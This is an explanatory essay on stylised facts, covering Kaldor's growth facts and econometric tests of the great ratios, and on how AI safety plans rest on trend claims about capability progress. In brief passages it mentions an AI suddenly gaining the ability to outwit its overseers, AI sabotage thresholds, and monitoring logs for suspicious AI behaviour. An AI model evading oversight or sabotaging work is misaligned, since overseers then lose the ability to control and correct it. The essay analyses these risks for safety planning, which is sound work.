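# Stylised facts about frontier AI progress: how safety models use them and how to test them against data

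## What a stylised fact is and why AI safety models start from them

A stylised fact is a broad empirical regularity, stated without its exceptions, that a researcher builds a model to explain or takes as given. One example is "people with more education earn more." Exceptions are easy to find. Someone who does a doctorate may give up six years of salary, and an academic job may never make up the loss. An economist modelling schooling and wages will still start from the general statement, and deal with doctoral students later or not at all.

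The term "stylised fact" comes from economics, but people who study the risks of advanced AI reason in much the same way. Some assume that AI systems improve steadily, others that they improve in leaps, and they use that assumption to work out how often to test new systems or how early to have safeguards ready. Such an argument, in equations or prose, is a safety model, and its assumption about the pace of progress is a trend claim. If the trend claim is wrong, the safeguards may come too late, even if the rest of the reasoning is careful.

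The sociologist Daniel Hirschman (2016), in *Stylized Facts in the Social Sciences*, defines stylised facts as "simple empirical regularities in need of explanation". One of his examples is that democracies rarely go to war with each other. A stylised fact reports that two things go together, or that something changes over time, and leaves the cause open. Whoever proposes one is also claiming that it deserves more attention than other regularities in the same data. Researchers then have to turn its everyday words into measurements. Hirschman points out that "race", for example, means something very concrete to a sociologist who works with one particular survey. "Capability", in statements about AI, also needs a concrete measure, and researchers have used several.

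### Kaldor's argument of 1961

In *Capital Accumulation and Economic Growth*, the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor (1961) assumed everyone agreed that a model must explain the characteristic features of the economy as people find them. He thought growth theorists were failing at this because they assumed away technical progress and uncertainty, then blamed those same factors when their results disagreed with the record. Kaldor wanted theorists to start from a summary of the relevant facts instead.

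But facts, as statisticians record them, come with so many "snags and qualifications" that nobody can summarise them accurately. Kaldor therefore let the theorist concentrate on broad tendencies and ignore individual detail, in a passage that the historian Robert Skidelsky (2017) quotes and defends in *Stylised Facts*. Using the "as if" method, the theorist constructs a hypothesis that could account for the tendencies, without vouching for their historical accuracy or sufficiency. For example, a theorist whose model has one constant rate of profit claims only that the economy behaved over several decades as if there were such a rate, and need not believe that any firm earned exactly that rate in any year. The method leaves open whether the tendencies are real and whether some other hypothesis would account for them equally well.

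Kaldor proposed six stylised facts about capitalist economies, which he expected to see over periods longer than a business cycle. Ron Smith (2019), in *The Great Ratios in economics*, reproduces the list. In plain words:

1. Total output and output per worker keep growing at a steady rate, and productivity growth shows no tendency to slow.
2. The amount of capital (machines, buildings, equipment) per worker keeps rising.
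3. The rate of profit on capital is steady, at least in developed countries, and well above the interest on safe government bonds.
4. Capital and output grow at about the same rate, so the ratio between them has no clear long-run trend.
5. The share of income that goes to profits moves with the share of output that goes into investment. Where the investment share is constant, profits and wages each take a constant share.
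6. Countries differ appreciably in how fast their productivity and output grow, with the fast-growing economies ranging from about 2 to 5 per cent a year.

Some of these facts follow from others. The profit share of income equals the rate of profit multiplied by the ratio of capital to output, so the share holds steady as long as the rate and the ratio both do. For example, if capital is worth three times a year's output and earns 10 per cent a year, profits are 30 per cent of income.

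The facts were hard to explain together, because a theory had to produce ever more capital per worker without a falling rate of profit. Kaldor thought the neoclassical theory of the day could not do this. In that theory, each additional machine per worker adds less output than the one before, so the return on capital should decline as capital accumulates. Adam Smith, Ricardo and Marx had also expected the rate of profit to fall, but for other reasons.

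Neoclassical economists then gave their model technical progress that makes labour more productive at a constant rate, which offsets the diminishing returns. In 2010 the economists Charles Jones and Paul Romer wrote that the neoclassical model embodied Kaldor's first five facts. Smith finds this ironic because Kaldor had put the facts forward as evidence against that model. The facts exposed a fault in one version of a theory but did not show which theory was right, which is a reason for caution about how much a set of stylised facts can decide. Robert Solow, a founder of neoclassical growth theory, had granted that the facts were stylised but thought it "possible to question whether they are facts", and later economists pursued that doubt with longer data series.

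Skidelsky also concedes that commitment to a set of stylised facts makes it very hard to detect a break in the trend, and that policies based on those facts may cause the break. A company that has built its testing schedule around steady AI progress has a reason to treat the first few results above the trend line as noise.

### The quantities behind a claim about AI progress

AI researchers study inputs such as computing power and results such as test scores in place of Kaldor's capital and output. Most claims about trends concern the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date by some stated measure. The measure has to be stated because a model can lead in mathematics and trail in something else.

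*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build these models. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections when it predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model still predicts text at the end, so lower is better. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. It also helped to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and use more computing power per question. The report finds that since January 2025 improvements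 have come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computing power when the model is used. A trend in pretraining alone may therefore miss a good part of what drives progress.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Its growth is the best-known AI trend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, cites an estimate that the compute used in frontier training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. A quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year doubles every log 2 / log *g* years, so fourfold annual growth means doubling every six months and a 1,024-fold increase over five years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a formal study of how fast to let AI advance while the productivity of safety research is uncertain, uses the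 same doubling time as background.

Growth of this kind is hard to read on an ordinary chart because the early values look almost flat next to the latest ones. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. A constant doubling time then appears as a straight line, which is usually what people mean when they call the growth of compute steady. The choice of scale affects how large each improvement looks. If the longest task that a model can usually complete goes from one hour to two, and then from two to four, the two increases look equal on a logarithmic scale, even though the second is twice as large in hours.

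The basic tool for measuring results is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. Some groups combine many benchmarks into a capability index that gives each model one score.

### "Scaling is steady" and "capability jumps recur"

Two informal claims about trends play the role in AI safety that Kaldor's list played in growth theory. One is that models improve at a predictable pace as developers add compute and data. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a strong version in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities behind the volatile public mood. He allows that the trend may not continue, then assumes that his sense of the pace is at least roughly right and spends the rest of the essay on the dangers that would follow. This is very close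 to Kaldor's "as if" method. Amodei reasons the same way in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where his argument is conditional on the scaling trend lasting another year or two.

The rival claim, that capability jumps recur, has a long history. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to transform the world gradually, as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions had (Scott Alexander, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*). Yudkowsky later had a similar argument with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expects each advance to add a little and to spread through the economy before the next one compounds it, while Yudkowsky expects erratic progress with sudden jumps (*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*). More recently, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves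 vs. Rising Tides*, used "crashing waves" for abrupt gains on narrow sets of tasks and "rising tides" for continuous gains across many, and their evidence from text-based work tasks favours rising tides.

A safety model's advice depends heavily on which claim it starts from. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) concludes that institutions can plan for a trend that is "steady rather than sudden". Suppose evaluators find today's best model safe and believe, from past experience, that a dangerous ability would take 16 times as much training compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, they have two years, and testing every six months gives them three more tests before then. But if a new training method delivers the equivalent of that sixteenfold increase in a single release, the ability appears between tests and the schedule is useless. Anyone who expects such releases needs safeguards in place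 beforehand, or a safety margin as wide as the largest jump they consider plausible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer's testing plan for a similar reason, arguing that the frequency of tests should not depend on noticing a jump, since by then the available protections may no longer be enough.

The two claims are often about different quantities, in which case both can be true even though they sound contradictory. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes a model's performance on its training objective, such as predicting the next word, which improves predictably with scale, from its particular capabilities, which may change unexpectedly. How real these unexpected changes are is disputed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the objection that some of the suddenness comes from all-or-nothing marking,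 where a nearly correct answer to a maths problem earns nothing, so gradual improvement doesn't show until the answers are exactly right. It also reports the reply that all-or-nothing success is often what matters in the real world.

The reply seems the stronger of the two for safety purposes, because the harm from an attacker's program depends on whether it works, not on how much partial credit it would earn. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* makes the same point about the largest risks. It argues that an AI's underlying intelligence could rise gradually while the ability that matters, such as outwitting the people who oversee it, arrives all at once. Anyone who bases a safety model on steady progress therefore has to specify what is rising steadily and show that the danger rises with it.

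### Level shifts and slope changes

"Jump" is also ambiguous. It can mean a level shift, a one-off gain after which progress continues at the old rate. People may also use it loosely for a slope change, a lasting change in the rate. In a made-up example, a capability index rises 10 points a year, and a jump occurs just after the end of year 2.

| End of year | Steady progress | Level shift of 10 points | Slope change to 20 points a year |
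|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 130 | 140 | 140 |
| 4 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| 5 | 150 | 160 | 180 |

The last two columns are identical at the end of year 3. An observer who sees the index at 140 knows that something changed, but can't tell whether it was the level or the slope until the columns differ a year later. The slope ratio is the rate of progress after the event divided by the rate before it. It is 1 for the level shift, excluding the jump itself, and 2 for the slope change.

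Suppose a score of 160 calls for stronger safeguards. Progress reaches that score in year 6 if it stays steady, in year 5 with the level shift and in year 4 with the slope change. For a threshold of 200, the years are 10, 9 and 6. A level shift leaves people one year less to prepare the safeguards whatever the threshold, whereas a slope change takes away more time the higher the threshold is.

Recurring jumps are hard to distinguish from a lasting change in slope. If a 10-point jump occurred every year on top of the ordinary 10-point gain, annual readings would be the same as if the slope had risen permanently to 20 points a year. Only more frequent measurements could separate the two, and the pace of frontier model releases limits how often we can measure.

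Real data can contain both patterns at once. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared several curves on four measures of capability. On three of them, a pair of straight lines fitted best, with reasoning models showing a one-off jump and then improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, and the fourth measure showed no acceleration, so the size and breadth of the change remain uncertain.

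The rate of progress can also rise continuously. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, each advance shortens the time to the next. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* observes that such a feedback loop could go fast without strictly being a discontinuity. A safety team that watches only for sudden jumps could therefore miss its beginning. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues for monitoring the rate of progress, because faster progress brings forward the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons whatever its cause. On that argument, a higher rate may justify extra precautions before anyone knows why it rose.

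## How economists tested Kaldor's facts

Kaldor offered very little evidence for his six facts. Arroyo Abad and Khalifa note in *What are stylized facts?* that his 1961 paper mentions only two countries, the United States and Britain, and contains no statistical analysis. He cited only one study, of Britain, to support the steady rate of profit. He could hardly have checked the facts worldwide, because the United Nations published most of the early GDP figures only in the late 1950s.

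Klein and Kosobud (1961) ran a more systematic test the same year in *Some Econometrics of Growth*. They examined what they called the "great ratios" of the American economy: saving to income, capital to output, wages to income, capital to labour, and the velocity of money (roughly, how many times a year the average dollar changes hands). They also examined the share of people in the labour force. If such a ratio were constant, theorists could calculate one quantity from the other and simplify their models. Klein and Kosobud took the logarithm of each ratio for 1900–1953, fitted a straight line to it over time, and checked whether the slope was too large to be explained by chance. Smith reports that they found a statistically significant trend in every ratio except wages to income and labour force participation.

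These results only partly supported Kaldor's list. The wage share was steady, as he had said, and the trend in capital per worker was consistent with his claim that it rises. But the ratio of capital to output also had a trend, and he had said it had no clear one. Growth theorists adopted his list anyway. When Solow asked in 1970 whether Kaldor's facts were true, there were already data that supported his doubts.

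### What "constant in the long run" can mean

Longer series did not settle the matter, partly because economists meant different things by "constant". Smith plots the share of wages in British income from 1760 to 2016, using Bank of England data. The share stays between 55 and 75 per cent, but with several visible shifts in level. *Time varying cointegration and the UK Great Ratios* (Kapetanios, Millard and colleagues, 2018) describes the recent shifts. The share fell from about 1970 to 1985 and partly recovered after 1995. Smith calls it a matter of judgement whether a series like this is stable.

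Klein and Kosobud used the simplest definition, in which a ratio is constant if a trend line fitted through it has no slope. A second definition uses elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 per cent change in another. If consumption rises by 1 per cent whenever GDP does, the elasticity is 1 and the ratio of consumption to GDP is constant.

A stricter definition requires the ratio to be stationary, which means that it fluctuates around a fixed average, with a spread that does not grow, so that the effect of any shock dies out. The usual contrast is a random walk, where each year's value is last year's value plus a random step and nothing pulls the series back. To tell them apart, economists estimate an equation for the yearly change in the logarithm of the ratio, *z*:

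Δ*z*ₜ = *μ* + *α* *z*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

Here *ε* is the random step and *μ* is a constant. If *α* is zero, the change in the ratio does not depend on its current level, so the ratio is a random walk. If *α* is −0.1, a tenth of any gap between the ratio and its average closes each year.

Cointegration extends the idea to pairs of variables. Consumption and income may each wander without returning to an old level, yet some combination of them may be stationary because they wander together. For their ratio to be constant, that combination has to be the difference of their logarithms, which means an elasticity of 1. Economists often find that consumption and income are cointegrated with an elasticity below 1, so the two move together in the long run but their ratio still drifts.

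### False trends and short samples

The trend test that Klein and Kosobud used can find trends where none exist. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 54 times, once for each year of their data, adding 1 to a running total for heads and subtracting 1 for tails. The total typically ends about seven steps from zero, and a line fitted through it will often slope clearly up or down. The usual formula for the margin of error assumes that each year's distance from the line is independent of the others. But each total is the previous total plus or minus 1, so the data contain much less evidence than the formula assumes, and the slope looks significant even though the coin is fair. The same problem, which statisticians call spurious regression, occurs when a researcher compares two unrelated random walks, which are series that build up from random steps like this running total.

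Smith thinks Klein and Kosobud's results may suffer from it, and adds that two world wars disturbed their sample. *A Reconsideration of the 'Great Ratios' of Economics* (1972) found that the errors in their regressions were correlated from year to year. Removing the correlation modified the conclusions, and the modified conclusions still held when later years were added to the data. This is somewhat reassuring, but the paper predates the standard test for a random walk, which Dickey and Fuller published in 1979.

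That test has the opposite weakness. It assumes a random walk unless the data reject it, and short samples rarely can. A ratio that closes 5 per cent of any gap from its long-run mean each year takes about 13 and a half years to close half of it. A 54-year sample covers only four such periods, too few to distinguish a slow return from no return. Economists who fail to reject the random walk may therefore have learned little. Another test assumes stationarity unless the data reject it, but it also needs long series to be reliable.

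The result of a test can depend heavily on the length of the series. Smith finds that the exchange rate between the dollar and the pound, adjusted for prices in the two countries, returns to a long-run level over 1792–2016. Over many shorter periods within those years he finds no such return, and much of the adjustment came after wars and other large shocks. The result also depends on the measure used, and sterling's value against a basket of currencies has a clear downward trend over the same two centuries.

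### Breaks and slow drift

In the survey by Kapetanios and colleagues, a study that applied these methods to the United States for 1949–1988 found weak support for constant ratios of consumption and investment to output. A later study of the G7 countries for 1972–1996 found almost none. Attfield and Temple (2010) then allowed the average of each ratio to shift at a few dates and found much stronger support in the data for Britain and the United States.

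Kapetanios and colleagues instead allowed the average to drift smoothly, because in a standard growth model the wage share depends partly on the mark-up that firms charge over their costs. If mark-ups rise over several decades, the wage share moves to a new level while the economy still fits the model. In British data, they found no cointegration for any pair of variables when they held the relationship fixed, but strong evidence of it when they let the relationship drift.

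This rescues the theory, but a ratio that returns to a moving level is much less useful than one that returns to a fixed level. If the level can move freely enough, almost any series will stay close to it. The method limits this problem by making the level drift slowly, but it still doesn't give theorists a single number for the wage share to put into a model.

### Seven relationships in 17 countries

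The largest of these tests supports several of the ratios. Chudik, Pesaran and Smith (2023), in *Revisiting the Great Ratios Hypothesis*, used data on 17 countries for 1870–2016. They suspected that wars, depressions and policy failures sometimes interrupt the return to a long-run relationship, which makes the relationship hard to estimate from one country's history. They estimated one long-run coefficient common to all the countries, and how quickly each country's variables move back together after drifting apart. A coefficient of 1 means a constant ratio. Countries whose variables do not move back together have almost no influence on the result.

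They also had to account for shocks that countries share, which make data from 17 countries less informative than 17 independent experiments. In the hardest of their simulations, with 17 countries and 100 years of data, conventional 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 68 per cent of the time. Intervals from a resampling method, which are shown here, contained it 94 per cent of the time.

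| Relationship | Long-run coefficient | 95% interval | Significantly different from 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption and GDP | 0.907 | 0.884–0.930 | Yes |
| Investment and GDP | 1.044 | 1.029–1.059 | Yes |
| Imports and exports | 0.967 | 0.961–0.973 | Yes |
| Public debt and GDP | 1.051 | 0.993–1.108 | No |
| Short and long interest rates | 1.010 | 0.912–1.108 | No |
| Inflation and long interest rates | 0.653 | 0.419–0.888 | Yes |
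| Inflation and money growth | 1.227 | 1.153–1.300 | Yes |

Chudik and colleagues count the first five as support, because the coefficients lie between 0.9 and 1.1. In *'Great ratios' in economics don't all add up*, a summary for general readers, Chudik, Pesaran and Smith concede that a nonbeliever could conclude from the same estimates that only two of the seven are statistically indistinguishable from 1. The summary gives the number of supported ratios as five in its introduction but four in its discussion of the results.

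Consumption is the doubtful case. With a coefficient of 0.907, the ratio of consumption to GDP falls by about 6 per cent when GDP per person doubles. This is easy to overlook over one generation, but if GDP per person grows 2 per cent a year, it rises about sixteenfold in 140 years and the ratio falls by nearly a quarter. Chudik and colleagues find this coefficient hard to explain, and suggest that governments may have taken over a growing part of consumption.

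Their results also support Kaldor less than they may seem to. The seven relationships do not include the wage share, the ratio of capital to output or the rate of profit. The method also gives little weight to countries where a relationship breaks down, so it mostly measures the relationship in countries where it holds.

### What a failed test rejects

Smith points to what philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem, which is that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own. A test of whether the wage share is constant also tests how the researcher measured wages, chose the years and calculated the margin of error, and any of these may be at fault if the test fails. For example, a shopkeeper's income is partly a wage and partly a profit, and how the researcher divides it affects the wage share a good deal. Similarly, computers have become much cheaper relative to health care, so a ratio of capital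 to output calculated at constant prices can depend heavily on which year's prices the economist uses.

Harding (2020), in *Econometric Foundations of the Great Ratios of Economics*, argues that the tests are at fault. He wants to explain why economists keep building the great ratios into their models even though they keep rejecting them in tests. He proves that if consumption and income were random walks with no long-run link between them, one would eventually become infinitely large relative to the other. Half the time consumption would be zero, and half the time households would be borrowing without limit. No real economy has looked like either extreme, so the observed data would be impossible under this assumption, and the standard tests cannot give valid answers.

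He argues persuasively that consumption and income cannot drift apart forever, but his version of the hypothesis only requires the ratio to stay away from those extremes. A wage share that moved between 40 and 80 per cent would satisfy it, but would be useless to a theorist who needs a constant.

Large samples cause a different problem. Summers (1991), in *The Scientific Illusion in Empirical Macroeconomics*, argues that every economic model is literally false, so with enough data a formal test will reject any of them. A model should instead be judged by how good an approximation it is for a given purpose. For example, the coefficient for imports and exports is 0.967, which is very close to 1, and the test rejects 1 only because the estimate is so precise.

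Researchers could use the Duhem–Quine problem to excuse any failed test, since there is always some measurement to blame. The best protection is to repeat the test with other reasonable measures and periods and see whether the result changes. Summers complains that advocates of formal methods usually condemn such exploration as "data mining". The practice seems much less objectionable if the researcher publishes all the results.

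### The same facts in opposed theories

The facts that Kaldor used against neoclassical growth theory later counted in its favour. Jones and Romer (2010), in *The New Kaldor Facts*, are especially impressed that a single neoclassical model accounts for the first five. But the modeller assumes the technical progress that drives growth. Kaldor wanted a theory that explained it as well, and Jones and Romer say that later growth theorists also sought to explain it.

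Jones and Romer also propose six new facts, including that growth has accelerated over thousands of years, from almost nothing to the rapid rates of the last century. Kaldor's first fact was that growth proceeds at a steady rate. Both can be true, because growth that accelerates over millennia can look steady over the decades Kaldor described. Two people who disagree about whether growth is steady or accelerating can therefore both be right if they have different periods in mind.

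### The dispute over the method

Jones and Romer say that Kaldor had a model in mind when he chose his facts, and admit that they do too. This is awkward for the method's defenders. Skidelsky responds to the charge that theory determines which facts economists notice by arguing that stylised facts come more from historical reflection and watchful observation than from abstract theory. That may describe how Kaldor came to believe his six facts, but it doesn't explain why he chose those six. Lawrence Boland, another writer on the method, thought the only special danger was circular argument, in which a theorist picks a fact because the theory implies it and then counts the fact as support for the theory.

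Arroyo Abad and Khalifa reply that circularity is a danger with any fact, so Boland's account doesn't distinguish stylised facts from others. They say a stylised fact differs from an ordinary one in that it does not follow validly from reliable data, and the researcher knows this and says so. It can still be useful. They reconstruct Kaldor's reasoning as a way to get a neglected theory considered. The theorist looks for things that the neglected theory would explain better than the accepted one, and keeps those that supporters of the accepted theory also consider relevant. This last condition stops theorists from choosing facts that only their own side believes.

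Arroyo Abad and Khalifa also expect the special status to be temporary. They think researchers should collect the missing data, then confirm the fact, narrow it or drop it. They judge that economists have confirmed most of Kaldor's facts, but mainly for developed countries. Angola's output per person, for instance, fell from about $1,100 to $744 by the end of the twentieth century. The exception among these facts is the steady return on capital. According to the textbook they rely on, it holds only for Britain, and in most other economies the return falls as the country develops. The profit rate Kaldor had cited was Britain's. He had said that neoclassical theory predicted a falling return, so his argument against that theory depended most on the fact that turned out to have the least support.

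Their verdict on the other facts looks too generous. If the return on capital falls while the profit share holds steady, the ratio of capital to output must rise. At least one more of Kaldor's facts must then fail, unless changes in depreciation or in the measures account for the difference. This fits the British data, in which Kapetanios and colleagues observe that the ratio of capital to output appears to trend upwards.

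Other defenders rely less on data. Lawson (1989), in *Abstraction, Tendencies and Stylised Facts*, justifies Kaldor's approach through philosophical realism, which treats a tendency as a real force in the economy that may be at work even when other forces hide it. This view can explain the exceptions, but it also makes a tendency hard to refute unless its supporters say when it should be visible.

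Summers defends stylised facts by pointing to their record. He invites readers to name one meaningful hypothesis about economic behaviour that fell into disrepute because of a formal statistical test, and he argues that informal work has changed minds much more often. His examples include Mehra and Prescott's comparison of the returns on shares and bonds, which showed a gap so large that standard theory could explain it only if investors were implausibly afraid of risk. Juselius (2010) draws nearly the opposite lesson from his paper, that statistical work should have a larger and more independent role in finding regularities. Her proposal would at least reduce the risk that theorists notice only the facts that suit them. Skidelsky adds that randomised trials, which work well for vaccines or cash transfers, are of little use for questions about whole economies.

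### Lessons for testing a coarse summary

Anyone who tests a statement such as "growth is steady" should decide beforehand how large a departure would matter for their purpose. Smith concludes that it may be sensible to treat a ratio as constant when studying long-run growth but not when studying business cycles. The purpose also matters when testing trends in AI. If a capability index rises 11 points a year, a plan that assumed 10 is off by only 1 point after a year but by 10 points after a decade.

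The researcher can then compare the confidence interval with that tolerance, instead of testing only whether the estimate differs from the exact value. If the interval lies inside the tolerance, the data support the summary. If it lies outside, they count against it, and if it straddles the edge, the result is inconclusive. With a tolerance of 0.9 to 1.1, the ratios of investment to GDP and imports to exports both pass, although the significance test rejected them. The significance test did not reject public debt or interest rates, but their results are narrowly inconclusive under this tolerance because their estimates are less precise.

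Researchers also need to set rules about breaks before they run the test. If they can add a break wherever the line fits badly, they can make almost any series look constant, so it helps to limit the number of breaks and to report the result without them. Finally, the test should use different data from the data that suggested the fact. Kaldor's steady rate of profit would have kept looking sound if economists had checked it only in Britain.

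## Safety plans and rules that depend on a trend claim

Kaldor numbered his facts, so economists knew what to test. Some AI safety plans also list their assumptions, but in others the trend claim is implicit in a definition or a legal threshold, and readers have to work out what it is before they can test it.

A trend claim may be about how fast developers increase inputs (compute, data and research effort), how much capability a given increase in inputs produces (returns), or how fast capability rises per year (pace). Pace depends on both input growth and returns. Suppose a capability index gains 10 points whenever inputs grow tenfold, and inputs grow tenfold each year. The index then gains 10 points a year. It would gain 20 points a year if inputs grew a hundredfold each year with unchanged returns, or if inputs kept growing tenfold and a new method doubled the returns. Someone who sees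 only the index can't tell these two cases apart, yet a safety plan may work in one and fail in the other.

The sorting depends on what counts as an input. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats overall capability as training compute multiplied by "compute multipliers", which are algorithmic improvements expressed as the extra compute they are worth. This product is called effective compute. A better algorithm raises the returns if training compute is the only input, but if the input is effective compute, it raises the input and leaves the returns unchanged.

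### Google DeepMind's approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, relies on an "approximate continuity" assumption that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The assumption doesn't specify how fast capabilities grow over time, because AI systems may speed up AI research. If they do, capabilities could leap within a few months and still be in line with the research effort, most of it done by AI.

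DeepMind's researchers assume that capability follows inputs, so they can prepare for the abilities that could plausibly appear within the next few steps of scaling and leave more distant ones for later. For example, they can improve the detection of misuse before models become good at cyberattacks. Releasing models one after another also becomes part of the safety method, because users may soon discover abilities that the company overlooked. Those discoveries improve extrapolation, which has to start from an accurate picture of what current models can do.

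The plan allows for jumps in ability if they don't take a model from incapable to reliable at a task in one step, are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and each affect only a narrow ability. A complicated attack needs many abilities, so the ones that had not jumped would probably still prevent it. If progress were entirely unpredictable, a wide enough safety margin would be impractical.

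When thousands of people try to improve one thing, their work splits into many smaller problems. If all of these problems must be solved, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If progress on one can substitute for progress on another, the separate gains tend to average out. As part of its evidence, the plan cites a historical search for exceptions by Grace and colleagues, who found several advances worth more than a century of earlier progress on some measure. They still concluded that such a jump in AI was relatively unlikely.

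The evidence from AI itself is strongest for broad benchmarks. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of the model's training compute. Owen extrapolated performance on two broad benchmarks through a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. This is less reassuring, because 20 points can separate a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds. At the fourfold annual growth in compute that the plan cites, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

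Progress on single tasks is less regular. On most tasks with reported sudden gains, the gain did not exceed 50 points. DeepMind's researchers found only a few rises from chance to above 90 per cent, including GPT-3's on a set of maths word problems. GPT-3's rise came with more than a tenfold increase in compute, so smaller increases in compute might have shown a gradual rise. Scoring with partial credit also smooths out many jumps, but the researchers concede that people may choose this scoring only after seeing a jump.

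They also considered mechanisms that could cause a jump in future, and found threshold effects the most convincing. For example, some prompting techniques help only once a model is large enough. They still judge a large jump unlikely, because other technologies also have thresholds but rarely show discontinuities.

If the assumption is false, a company may face an ability it had put off preparing for. Under the plan, a wholly new paradigm for building AI would require a fundamental rethink. A smaller discovery could also suddenly give users abilities that never went through safety testing, for example if someone outside the company found a cheap technique that greatly improved models already on sale. Many academic studies of smooth scaling held such techniques fixed, so they are weak evidence about this case.

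The assumption is also hard to refute. Research effort by AI systems counts as an input, so almost any jump in capability over a short calendar period fits the assumption if the AI systems did enough research. A test needs a measure of that effort that is not inferred from the resulting gain in capability.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has a threshold for automated research that depends on a claim about pace. Anthropic can reach it with models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or through "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

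- Anthropic must "observe or expect" aggregate AI capabilities to progress at twice the baseline rate.
- The new rate must be double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to AI research. It must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed without them over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or higher general productivity.
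- It must seem likely that a continuation of the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

The slope ratio must be at least 2 against both baselines. If the fastest sustained rate in the past was 10 index points a year, and Anthropic would now expect 8 without AI's help, progress has to reach 20 points a year, double the higher baseline.

Doubling the rate of progress takes more than twice the research labour. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of that growth, a factor of 81, into one. If compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would ordinarily take three years. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so extra labour alone gives diminishing returns. For a rough estimate, Cotra assumes that labour and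 experimental compute matter equally, in which case tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour. Her range is four to nine times at the start, and perhaps ten after some months, when researchers have used up the easier discoveries.

The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is different from doubling the rate of capability progress, so Anthropic clarified in April that it meant aggregate capabilities.

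The July revision also covered the case where AI speeds up research but only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose progress would have slowed to 5 points a year because new ideas were harder to find, but AI tools keep it at 10, the previous record. AI has doubled the pace from what it would otherwise have been, but the slope ratio against the past is only 1. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the slowdown might continue to cancel the gains from AI. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. But AI systems could take over most of the research whatever the pace of progress, and people might then struggle to check it. Anthropic's separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings covers part of that danger.

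The case for the acceleration threshold is that faster AI research could make every other threat in the policy develop very quickly. This doesn't establish that the danger begins at a doubling of the rate of progress, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The baseline is a bigger difficulty. Nobody can observe how fast AI would progress today without AI's help. Past progress is observable, but if it came in bursts, a threshold based on the fastest burst would be high and may be triggered late.

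A late alarm would delay the measures Anthropic plans for this threshold. They include ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, and outside review of its risk reports. Even past the threshold, Anthropic commits to delaying development only in some situations, such as when it has clear evidence of a lead over competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

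The words "or expect" let Anthropic act before the benchmark results arrive, but it then relies on a forecast instead of a measurement. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress.

### The EU's compute threshold

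The European Union's AI Act uses a cruder claim about returns, that a model trained with enough compute is probably capable enough to need special rules. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that, under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that it does. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities. The provider of a model that poses systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a similar threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

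Compute is a practical target for regulation because it is scarce, expensive and fairly easy to track. Pretraining loss is predictable and correlates reasonably well with practical abilities, so regulators can also use compute to estimate roughly what a model will be able to do before training finishes. Regulating by compute also lets them leave small companies alone.

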